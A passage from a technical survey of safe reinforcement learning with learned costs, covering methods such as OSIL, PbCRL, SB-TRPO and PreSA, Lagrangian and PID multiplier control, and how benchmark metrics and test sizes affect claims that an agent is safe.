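More demonstrations didn't reliably help SafeQIL. With 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, its cost was 57, 58, 100 and 77 on Push, and 34, 30, 34 and 44 on Goal, although the return on Goal was highest with 160. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect, but didn't test, that the demonstrator's strategy changed between recording sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions.

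### OSIL and examples of what to avoid

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from a small set of undesirable runs and a large set of ordinary ones, which are successful runs with costs ranging from low to high. Neither set includes rewards or costs. A company could assemble the undesirable set by picking out recordings of cars running red lights. In the experiments, a script chose 50 undesirable runs at random from successful runs with a true cost in the top 30 per cent.

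OSIL fits its cost model with the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming that every undesirable run is worse than every ordinary one. This assumption is sometimes false, but it holds on average. In Goal, the average true cost was 84 for undesirable runs and 39 for ordinary ones. The policy then copies the ordinary runs while avoiding actions with a high predicted future cost. Copying replaces the missing reward, so the method depends on having recordings of successful runs.

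Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8 across three speed-limit tasks and Circle, Goal and Button, with five seeds per task. They measured cost on a scale where 0 is the cost of an oracle agent trained with the true reward and cost, and 1 is the maximum cost. Ratios on this scale can exaggerate differences. For example, if the oracle's cost were 20 and the maximum were 220, scores of 0.05 and 0.14 would differ by a factor of 2.8, but the actual costs would be 30 and 48.

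Replacing OSIL's learned cost with the true cost made almost no difference on the speed tasks and improved its results on Circle. On Goal and Button, OSIL behaved safely with either cost but had a lower return with the learned one. This may be because the undesirable runs had higher average returns than the ordinary ones on all six tasks. The cost model cannot separate danger from success in these runs, so it may penalise both.

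On Circle, performance declined gradually as the researchers reduced the undesirable runs from 50 to 5, or replaced up to half of them with ordinary runs. With a fifth replaced, OSIL still beat the other methods. But when the undesirable runs were unsuccessful as well as unsafe, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that an agent may not learn to avoid a danger that is missing from the undesirable runs.

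### When demonstrations are the better choice

Demonstrations work best when someone can perform a task safely but can't define the limit, and when labelling would take too long. For Goal with the Point robot, Chirra and colleagues used millions of simulated labels, while SafeQIL used 40 human runs, though these weren't enough to bring the cost below 25. Demonstrations also don't require letting a robot do something dangerous, and many recordings already exist for some tasks, such as driving.

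However, careful demonstrators don't show how much risk is acceptable. The human demonstrator's runs for SafeQIL had no safety cost, so they are equally consistent with a cost threshold of 0 and one of 25. Accept-or-reject labels provide this information.

Sometimes nobody can give a demonstration. Doggo, for example, has too many joints for a person to coordinate with a keyboard. People also can't demonstrate a task beyond their abilities, but they may still recognise and label an unsafe attempt.

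## Training the agent under the learned constraint

Once the cost model is fitted, standard constrained training can begin. Li and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian, which works the same way with a learned cost as with the true one and has the same weaknesses.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent completes a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. The cost model gives each step in those runs a cost.
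3. PPO updates the policy, weighing reward against cost.
4. The algorithm updates the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is the weight on cost.

For the third step, two extra neural networks predict how much reward and cost will follow from each state. An action's reward advantage $A^R$ is how much more reward it brings than predicted, and its cost advantage $A^C$ is how much more cost. PPO makes an action more likely if $A^R-\lambda A^C$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, a shortcut past a hazard might bring 2 more reward than predicted and 1 more cost. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1, the result is $2-1=1$, and the robot will take the shortcut more often. If $\lambda$ is 3, the result is $2-3=-1$, and the robot will take it less often. PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy, because runs collected with one policy are a poor guide to how a very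 different policy would perform.

The fourth step uses the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + K(\hat C-d)\big).$$

Here $\hat C$ is the average learned cost per episode in the batch, $d$ is the threshold, and $K$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The rule doesn't use the true cost, so if the cost model underestimates the danger, the multiplier settles too low and none of the four steps corrects it.

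### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose the threshold is 25, $K$ is 0.02 and the multiplier starts at 1.0. Suppose also that a multiplier of 0.8 would hold the cost steady.

- In round 1, the average cost is 45, which is 20 too high. The multiplier rises by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, to 1.4.
- In round 2, the cost is 35, and the multiplier rises by 0.2, to 1.6.
- In round 3, the cost is exactly 25, and the multiplier stays at 1.6.

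The policy now meets the constraint, but the multiplier is twice as high as it needs to be, so the policy keeps getting more cautious and the cost drops below the limit of 25. At a cost of 15, the multiplier would take four rounds to return to 0.8. Even then it keeps falling, because the cost is still below the limit. By the time the cost has climbed back to 25, the multiplier is too low, and the cost overshoots the limit again.

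Using the true cost, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They attribute this to the multiplier being a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. Because of the oscillation, the finished agent's cost depends partly on when training stops.

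Raising $K$ makes the waves shorter and smaller until they disappear. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, however, raising $K$ also lowered the return. A batch of runs gives a noisy estimate of the average cost, and with a large $K$ this noise made the multiplier swing between extremes.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues instead adopt the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. Their multiplier is

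$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess $\hat C-d$, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, this is the plain method.

The table continues the example by one round and adds a proportional term with $K_P = 0.04$. Both versions use the same costs so that they can be compared.

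| Round | Average cost | Plain multiplier | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The proportional term reacts strongly to the first violation and weakens as the cost approaches the threshold. In real training, the stronger early reaction would also lower the cost sooner, so the running total would stay smaller.

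The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, the plain multiplier falls by 0.1, because 20 is still below the limit of 25. A derivative term with $K_D = 0.04$ adds 0.4 to the multiplier, which slows the climb.

In Stooke and colleagues' tests, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. In Doggo's Button task, adding the derivative term also removed the overshoot. Later evidence is mixed. Ji and colleagues found that PPO with PID control spent less of its training far above the limit than plain PPO-Lagrangian. Yet in their single-robot results, the PID version finished above the limit on 11 of 26 tasks and the plain version on seven. A steadier cost during training evidently doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no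 significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning.

All these tests used the true cost, but the unit of a learned cost can be arbitrary. If a new cost model doubles every cost, the multiplier has to halve to have the same effect, and settings that worked before may no longer work. Stooke and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for rewards by multiplying those in the Point robot's Goal task by 0.1 and by 10, which greatly changed the course of training. When they rescaled the influence of cost on each update to match that of reward, training was nearly identical at both of these scales and the original one. The same correction should help with learned costs, though they didn't test this.

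### Refreshing the cost model

A cost model is most reliable on runs similar to those it learned from, but the agent's runs change during training. Suppose none of the labelled runs passes through a narrow gap between two hazards. The model may then assign the gap almost no cost, even though the agent usually clips a hazard there. If the gap is on the shortest route to the goal, the agent will soon learn to use it, because training favours behaviour with high reward and low predicted cost. Training therefore tends to lead the agent to places where the model underestimates danger. New labels can correct these errors, but only if someone keeps providing them.

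The rater labels new runs during training, and PbCRL adds them to its data to refit the cost model and adjust the dead zone. To test whether refitting the cost model matters, Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with a version that keeps the initial cost model throughout. A script supplied all the labels, and the table shows means and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Task and limit | Model fitted only beforehand: true cost | With refreshing: true cost | Return beforehand / refreshed |
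|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 22.7 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 2.0 | 24.8 / 23.4 |
| Push, 35 | 37.5 ± 5.0 | 34.9 ± 3.1 | 3.8 / 3.2 |

On Goal, refreshing brought the agent from above the limit to below it, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. On Push, the difference is about what chance could produce with five seeds.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the refresh helped. The refreshed model was trained on up to 2,000 more labels, those labels came from the agent's own runs, and the dead zone also changed. A fairer test would give the unrefreshed model 2,000 extra labels on old runs.

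The benefit may also be larger in practice. A designer would have no agent trained with the true cost to supply the first recordings, so the new agent's runs would differ more from the model's training data.

### Training for zero violations

If any violation is unacceptable, the threshold has to be zero. Under the plain multiplier rule, the multiplier can then rise but never fall, because the true cost is never negative and so neither is $\hat C-0$. PbCRL also has a threshold of zero but avoids this problem because its learned costs can be negative.

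*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) presents an algorithm designed for this case. The algorithm builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. The set of policies within that limit is the trust region.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a well-known constrained version of TRPO, searches the trust region for the highest-reward policy that meets the cost threshold. If there is none, it makes a recovery update, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. With a threshold of zero, recovery can take up much of the training. It can also keep the agent from learning its task. If a robot keeps bumping into things in the corridor that leads to its goal, the quickest way to lower the cost is to stop entering the corridor, and the robot then never learns to get through it safely.

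SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would give CPO. Wagner and colleagues set it to 0.75 on every task.

The algorithm computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 1. With $\beta = 0.75$, the update has to lower the cost by 3. A mixture of 80 per cent cost step and 20 per cent reward step does that, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. If the reward step alone lowered the cost by 3 or more, the algorithm would use only that step.

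Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update reaches the lowest possible cost, and the highest reward available at that cost, when there are finitely many states and actions. For the practical version, which uses approximations, they prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that the reward doesn't fall if the cost step doesn't conflict with increasing it.

The experiments tested the algorithm on the hardest level of several Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every method had five seeds, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of zero. The table gives average return, average cost and the share of episodes without any violation.

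| Method | Goal (Point) | Circle (Car) |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
| PPO with PID control | −2.3 / 17 / 81% | 1.3 / 27 / 91% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 / 17 / 79% | 13 / 18 / 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 1.0 / 0.98 / 99% |

On Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and had a much higher return. An analysis of the updates supports the explanation about recovery. On this task, most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more to the direction of higher reward, while most of SB-TRPO's were within 60 to 70 degrees of it.

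On the Goal task, nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. CPO was safer, but it lost reward, so its robot did worse at the task than one that stood still. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining violations come partly from rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and they recommend adding safeguards when deploying such an agent.

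With a looser limit of 15, the other methods became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

These results depend on every agent having received the simulator's true cost. Combining a zero threshold with a learned cost would be harder. With the cost model of Chirra and colleagues, every harmless state wrongly marked as unsafe would be forbidden. TraCeS assigns a step zero cost only if its model is entirely certain that the step is harmless, so even ordinary driving could exceed the limit.

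### Learning a policy without a cost model

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) leave out the cost model. They argue that errors in learned rewards and costs build up over long runs, and that constrained training adds more errors. Their method, PreSA, learns from a fixed set of recorded segments. For each pair of segments, a rater chooses the one that does the task better and labels each as safe or unsafe.

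PreSA first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to copy the recordings. It then trains a new policy $\pi$, starting from that copy, and gives each segment the score

$$\psi = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ here only sets the scale. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference to take the recorded actions. Safe segments should score above the average $z$ and unsafe ones below it. PreSA treats $p=\sigma\big(y(\psi-z)\big)$ as the probability that the policy classifies a segment correctly, where $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=-1$ for an unsafe one.

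If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the reference to take each action in a safe segment of ten steps, then with $\beta=1$ and $z=0$ the score is 1.82 and $p$ is 0.86. For an unsafe segment with the same score, $p$ would be 0.14, and training would make those actions less likely.

PreSA fits the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry formula that uses similar scores, which makes the actions in the better segments more likely. It does this under the constraint that the average $p$ is at least some value $\delta$. PreSA still uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance the fit against the constraint, but it needs no new runs.

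The setting $\delta$ controls how strictly the policy must follow the labels. It doesn't correspond to a specific number of unsafe steps, because the cost limit enters only through the labels. In the benchmark tests, a script labeled the segments, scaling the limit to each segment's length. An episode limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 for a segment of 100 steps, so an episode with ten unsafe steps close together contains an unsafe segment even though the episode as a whole is well within its limit. Gong and colleagues also ran a small driving study with labels from people.

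#### What the bound covers

Gong and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for the safety constraint. Let $\hat F$ be the average $p$ over $N$ recorded segments, and $F$ the average over all segments that the same source could produce. With probability at least $1-q$,

$$|F-\hat F| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2N}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily policies of this kind could fit random labels. With 20,000 independent segments and $q=0.05$, the second term is about 0.01, but $\mathfrak{R}_N$ can be much larger for a flexible neural network.

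The bound doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that a policy that satisfies the constraint on the data will, with high confidence, "remain safe when deployed". It covers new segments from the same source as the recordings, but a deployed policy produces its own segments. If a car drifts slightly further from the centre of the lane than any recorded car did, it reaches states that are missing from the data, where its next action may be even worse. The bound doesn't limit how often this happens.

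A second gap is that, even on the recorded data, $F$ measures whether the policy favours safe segments over unsafe ones relative to the reference policy, not the probability that a run will be safe. Like Haroon and Fleming's certificate, the bound concerns the data, so the policy's own behaviour still has to be tested.

### Violations during training

An agent can meet its constraint at the end of training after violating it thousands of times during training. Suppose training takes 20,000 episodes, and the agent averages 60 unsafe steps per episode in the first 5,000 and 20 in the rest. The finished agent is within a limit of 25 per episode, but the average over all of training is 30, and half of the 600,000 unsafe steps occur in the first quarter.

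These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world in cases where simulators are inadequate. OpenAI released Safety Gym to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints while they train. Eckel and colleagues point out that many benchmark studies have compared only the final policies.

Lagrangian training does little to prevent early violations, because the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy for the learned constraint, but they assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that, under such an assumption, many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. PID control shortens the period of violations but doesn't eliminate it. SB-TRPO doesn't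 address early violations, since Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

*Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. In a Car Goal task, its average cost in the training data was 0.22, compared with 13.72 for PID control and 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its task reward was nearly the same. At least 99 per cent of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have had an average cost of at least 22. This method also used the true cost rather than one learned from human feedback.

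With a learned constraint, the cost model itself needs examples of danger. If the model starts untrained, as in the method of Chirra and colleagues, it cannot steer the agent away from hazards until some runs have entered them. PbCRL fits the model beforehand, so a constraint is in place from the first round, but another agent had to produce the recorded unsafe runs used to train it.

Two approaches from earlier sections avoid violations during training. Bennett and colleagues' algorithm takes no unsafe actions as long as its strict assumptions hold. Methods that learn only from recordings, such as PreSA and OSIL, never run the agent during training, so violations can occur only when someone tests or deploys the finished policy. Until then, there is no direct evidence of how the policy behaves.

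## Measuring safety and task performance

A policy can satisfy its cost model and still break the limit people intended, so researchers have to run the finished policy and count its violations. They use different thresholds, measures and numbers of test episodes, and each of these choices can determine whether a policy counts as safe.

### An evaluation protocol

A sound test has six steps:

1. Set the threshold before training.
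2. Stop training and freeze the policy.
3. Run the policy in new episodes.
4. Score these episodes with the true cost, not the cost model.
5. Report the average return next to the cost.
6. Give an oracle agent and an unconstrained agent the same test.

Low and colleagues run each finished policy for 100 episodes in separate environments and report its return, its true cost and the number of labelled runs it needed. Wagner and colleagues instead average results over the last 50 episodes of training. On the Goal task, their policy changes about every 20 episodes, so those 50 episodes come from at least three versions of the policy. If the cost is still rising and falling, the average may not describe the final version.

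Grading a policy with the cost model it was trained with would repeat any mistakes in that model. Li and colleagues' Button agent, for example, would have passed such a test. If there is no true cost to measure, people have to judge the final episodes, preferably without knowing which method produced them.

The return matters because an agent can be safe by doing nothing useful. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm called CPQ on simulated driving tasks. It used only about 5 per cent of its cost limit, but its return was below the lowest on record for those tasks.

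Ray and colleagues include unconstrained agents to show that their tasks aren't safe by default. If an agent trained on reward alone already stays within the limit, the same result can't be credited to a learned constraint. The oracle agent, which has the true cost, shows how much of a violation could come from constrained training itself. On level 2 of Circle with the Point robot, Low and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian oracle averaged a cost of 29.1 against a limit of 25. An agent with a learned constraint and a cost of 29 would have done no worse than this oracle.

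### What each measure hides

Suppose a robot completes ten test episodes of 1,000 steps each. It takes 10 unsafe steps in each of nine episodes and 150 in the other. The limit is 25.

| Measure | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost | 24 | Within the limit |
| Normalised cost (average cost divided by the limit) | 0.96 | Safe, because it is below 1 |
| Violation rate per step | 2.4% | About one step in 42 is unsafe |
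| Satisfaction rate | 90% | One episode in ten exceeds the limit |
| Share of episodes with no unsafe step | 0% | Fails if the limit is zero |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 150 | Six times the limit |

This robot satisfies the usual constraint on average cost despite its one very bad episode. The average can also obscure what kind of harm occurred. Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, but Ray and colleagues combine these costs in their experiments, so 20 steps in a hazard count the same as 20 steps in contact with a moving object.

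For tasks with a limit of zero, Chirra and colleagues use the violation rate per step and treat all rates below 1 per cent as equally safe. That allows almost ten unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so their comparison of methods treats a nominally hard constraint as a soft one. The rate also doesn't show how violations cluster. A rate of 0.5 per cent could mean five unsafe steps in every episode, or 500 in one episode out of 100.

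The satisfaction rate does separate these two cases, but it doesn't distinguish an episode with a cost of 26 from one with a cost of 150, so it is best to report it with the average cost of the worst episodes. Ray and colleagues mention this average, known as the conditional value at risk, as another quantity that a constraint could limit.

Wagner and colleagues measure the satisfaction rate for a limit of zero, which they call safety probability. They also combine safety and performance in a "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. Ranking algorithms by safe reward instead of return can reverse their order. On level 2 of Goal with the Point robot, an algorithm called CUP had three times the return of SB-TRPO (7.2 against 2.4). Only 15 per cent of CUP's episodes were free of violations, compared with 68 per cent for SB-TRPO, so its safe reward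 was lower (0.95 against 1.6).

Safe reward becomes misleading when returns are negative, because replacing a negative return with zero for a violation raises the average. In the same task, CPO had an average return of −1.5, but its violations raised its safe reward to −1.3.

#### Cost over the whole of training

The cost rate is the total cost of all training episodes divided by the total number of steps, so it describes training rather than the finished policy. Multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with the limit.

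Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to the total cost partly because it allows comparisons between training runs of somewhat different lengths. They acknowledge that a much longer run can dilute early violations. In the earlier example, 20,000 training episodes had 600,000 unsafe steps, or 30 per episode. Another 20,000 episodes with 20 unsafe steps each would lower the average to 25, which meets the limit, even though the total number of unsafe steps would rise to a million. Ray and colleagues also note that the cost rate does not show oscillation, because a run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25.

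For learned constraints, the rate should also include runs made only to obtain labels. Low and colleagues point out that the method of Chirra and colleagues uses a separate environment to collect the runs it shows to the rater. If a supervisor had to watch a real robot perform those runs, any collisions during them would be as harmful as any others.

### The scoring rules of the benchmarks

#### Safety Gym

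In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed ranking any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet it after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has a higher return and the other a lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

To compare algorithms across tasks, they divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

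$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{E}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}.$$

Here $J_r$ is the average return, $J_c$ the average episode cost, $\rho_c$ the cost rate and $d$ the limit. The superscript $E$ marks PPO's values. If the limit is 25, PPO's average episode cost is 50 and the agent's is 30, the violation score $\bar M_c$ is 5/25, or 0.2. An agent with an average cost of 10 scores 0, the same as one with an average cost of 25. Because the score is never negative, a cost below the limit on one task cannot offset a violation on another.

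Averaged over 18 tasks, CPO had a normalised return of 0.78 and a violation score of 0.59, while PPO-Lagrangian had 0.24 and 0.03. Under the rule, PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher despite its much lower return, if 0.03 counts as close enough to zero. Both algorithms trained with the true cost.

#### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues fixed the limit at 25 and supplied a shared library of 16 algorithms, so researchers no longer have to implement each comparison method themselves. However, scores from the two collections are not interchangeable. The hazard cost differs, and Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical models of the Point and Car robots because the robots oscillated too much.

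Formal definitions of the cost limit also differ. Ray and colleagues apply it to the undiscounted total of an episode's costs, while Ji and colleagues apply it to a discounted total. If a robot takes one unsafe step every 40 steps, and each adds a cost of 1, its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 25. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total is about 2. A limit of 25 is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which total it applies to.

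#### DSRL

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), tests agents that learn only from recordings, so there is no cost rate to report. The benchmark ranks safety first and return second, followed by performance under unfamiliar conditions and with misleading recordings. It scales return between the lowest and highest values recorded for the task. The highest may come from an unsafe run, so even the best safe policy may score well below the top.

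DSRL's safety measure is the normalised cost

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the policy's average episode cost, $\kappa$ is the limit and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Policies that score below 1 count as safe. The measure isn't much use for hard constraints, because with a limit of zero the score depends mainly on $\epsilon$. For an average cost of 1, it would be 11 if $\epsilon$ were 0.1 and 101 if $\epsilon$ were 0.01.

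Earlier studies usually tested a single cost limit. Liu and colleagues test three and average the normalised costs, to see whether a method can adapt to different limits. But the average can hide a failure to adapt. *FAWAC* (2024) uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 on one group of DSRL tasks. A policy that ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 15 would have normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average, 0.875, is below 1 and so counts as safe, although the policy exceeds the strictest limit by half.

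This probably happened in the original benchmark. One of its comparison methods copies all the recorded runs, whatever the limit. On level 1 of Goal with the Point robot, this method averaged 0.95 across the three limits and counted as safe. If each of those limits was also double the one before, a policy with the same cost at every limit would have to score 1.63 at the strictest one to average 0.95.

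Averaging over tasks can similarly hide violations. A method that copied only safe runs had an average normalised cost of 0.60 on the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, although it exceeded the limit on two of them. Under the 2019 rule, the average would still have reflected those two violations.

Gong and colleagues apply the three-limit test to policies trained on simulated preferences and safety labels. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) keeps DSRL's measures but uses a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. A normalised cost of 0.9 can therefore mean an average cost of 9 under a limit of 10, an average cost of 4.5 under a limit of 5, or an average over three limits. The 2026 paper states that its results concern average episode cost, not whether the agent was safe in every state.

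### How reporting choices change the verdict

#### The limit

On Goal, Li and colleagues use a limit of 20, Ji and colleagues use 25 and Chirra and colleagues use 40. Unconstrained PPO averaged 48.2 in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, so meeting a limit of 40 means reducing that average by 17 per cent, while meeting a limit of 20 means reducing it by 59 per cent.

Chirra and colleagues' Point agent averaged a cost of 35.1 on Goal and passed. It would have failed under either of the other limits, though it might have behaved more safely if trained for one of them. A claim that an agent is safe therefore needs to state the cost limit and, ideally, the cost of an unconstrained agent on the same task.

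#### The best seed and the average seed

Chirra and colleagues compare their method's average result over six seeds with the result of the single best seed for each oracle method. They explain that the oracle is an upper bound, which their method should match but need not beat.

This comparison understates how well the learned constraint does on return. If an oracle's returns are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the best of six seeds will average about 25. A method that also averages 20 would then appear to achieve only 80 per cent of the oracle's return. Chirra and colleagues report that their method came within about 80 per cent of the best PPO-Lagrangian seed on seven of 11 tasks, so some of that gap may come from the choice of seed.

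Reporting only the best seed removes useful information about safety. If two of the oracle's six seeds broke the limit, constrained training would be unreliable even with a perfect cost function, but the table would not show this.

#### An average that hides unsafe seeds

In one test by Low and colleagues, agents learned level 2 of Circle with the Point robot from 1,000 runs labelled by a script. The average true cost was 22.1, with a standard deviation of 17.7. The method counts as non-violating because the average is below the threshold of 25.

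The standard deviation of 17.7 was calculated over eight seeds, each tested for 100 episodes, and it means that at least one policy broke the cost limit of 25. If every seed's average cost had been between 0 and 25, with an overall mean of 22.1, the standard deviation could not have been larger than about 8.6. For it to reach 17.7, at least one seed must have averaged 34 or more.

The result also leaves the method's true average uncertain. Dividing the standard deviation of 17.7 by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 6.3, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 7 to 37. On the same task, the PPO-Lagrangian oracle has an average of 29.1 and a standard deviation of 6.0, which gives an interval from about 24 to 34. The table classifies the first method as within the limit and the oracle as violating it, but both classifications are uncertain because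 both intervals include the limit.

#### What a standard deviation covers

A "±" value can describe the spread between seeds, the spread between episodes or the uncertainty of an average. Chirra and colleagues give the standard error over six seeds, so their Point Goal cost of 35.1 ± 1.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6, which is the figure to compare with those of Low and colleagues.

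Sometimes a paper's explanation of its standard deviations cannot be right. Wagner and colleagues describe theirs as variation across five seeds, and they report a cost of 0.98 ± 6.63 for CPO on Circle with the Car robot. Five costs that average 0.98 add up to 4.9, and they vary most when one seed has all 4.9 and the others have zero. The standard deviation is then only 2.2, so the figure of 6.63 must include some other variation, perhaps between single episodes. Readers who took it for the spread between seeds would greatly overestimate how much CPO's training runs differed.

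### How many episodes a claim needs

Rare, severe episodes make short tests unreliable. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 90 per cent of episodes and 150 in the rest, for a true average of 24. A ten-episode test has a 35 per cent chance of containing no bad episodes, which gives an average of 10. It has a 39 per cent chance of containing exactly one, which gives 24, and a 26 per cent chance of containing two or more, which gives 38 or higher. The same policy can therefore look very safe, pass narrowly or fail clearly.

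When the average cost is close to the limit, it takes many episodes to tell whether the true average is within it. In this example, the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 42, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.5, half the distance between 24 and 25, would take about 7,000 episodes.

Choosing which version of a policy to report can also make the policy look safer than it is. Suppose training saves five versions, each of which behaves unsafely in 10 per cent of episodes. If each version is tested for ten episodes, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one shows no unsafe episodes. Whoever picks that version has to test it again on new episodes, because the first result influenced the choice.

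#### Claims about the violation rate

A test with no violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If each episode has a probability $p$ of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the probability that none of $n$ episodes does so is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

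The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Episodes, none with a violation | Upper 95% bound on the violation rate | Who tests with this many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Ji and colleagues |
| 20 | 14% | Liu and colleagues, for each limit and seed |
| 50 | 5.8% | Wagner and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | Low and colleagues |
| 299 | 1.0% | |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | |

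With one violation in $n$ episodes, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$ when $n$ is large. For small tests, an exact calculation is better. The robot that exceeded its limit in one of ten episodes has an observed violation rate of 10 per cent, but its true rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

To support the claim that at least 90 per cent of episodes are acceptable, a researcher needs 29 episodes without a violation, or 100 episodes with violations in no more than four. Low and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each policy, which would be enough to check their 90 per cent requirement this way.

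The bound must be calculated from the number of episodes, not steps, because a robot that is inside a hazard at one step will probably still be there at the next. Treating the 100,000 steps in a hundred episodes as independent would give a bound of 0.003 per cent, which the data don't support.

Training seeds need to be counted separately from episodes. Eight policies with 100 clean episodes each provide 800 episodes, but only eight examples of what training produces. If all eight policies meet the limit, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of new training runs that would fail is still 31 per cent. With three seeds, as in DSRL, it is 63 per cent. These bounds matter to someone who plans to train the agent again, while someone who will use one frozen policy needs many episodes of that policy.

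All these bounds apply only to episodes drawn in the same way as the test episodes. Safety Gym randomizes layouts but keeps settings such as the number of hazards fixed, so a hundred episodes without a violation on floors with eight hazards provide no bound for a floor with 20.

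## What the benchmark results show

Four studies compare RLSF, PbCRL, TraCeS and PreSA with other methods on simulated tasks. In all the comparisons in this section, a script derived the labels from the true cost. The studies differ in almost every other setting that affects the outcome.

| Study | Method | Tasks | What the script labelled | Cost limit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | RLSF | 11 | Every step in Goal and Push, whole runs in the rest | 40 for Goal, 35 for Push, 0 for the rest | 6 |
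| Li and colleagues | PbCRL | 6 | Pairs of runs (which is safer, and whether each is safe) | 5 for speed tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push, 40 for Button | 5 |
| Low and colleagues | TraCeS | 12 | Every 5 or 20 steps, whether the total cost was still within the limit | 25 | 8 |
| Gong and colleagues | PreSA | 17 | Pairs of recorded segments (which does the task better, and whether each is safe) | Three limits per task | 3 |

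### When the agent knows the limit

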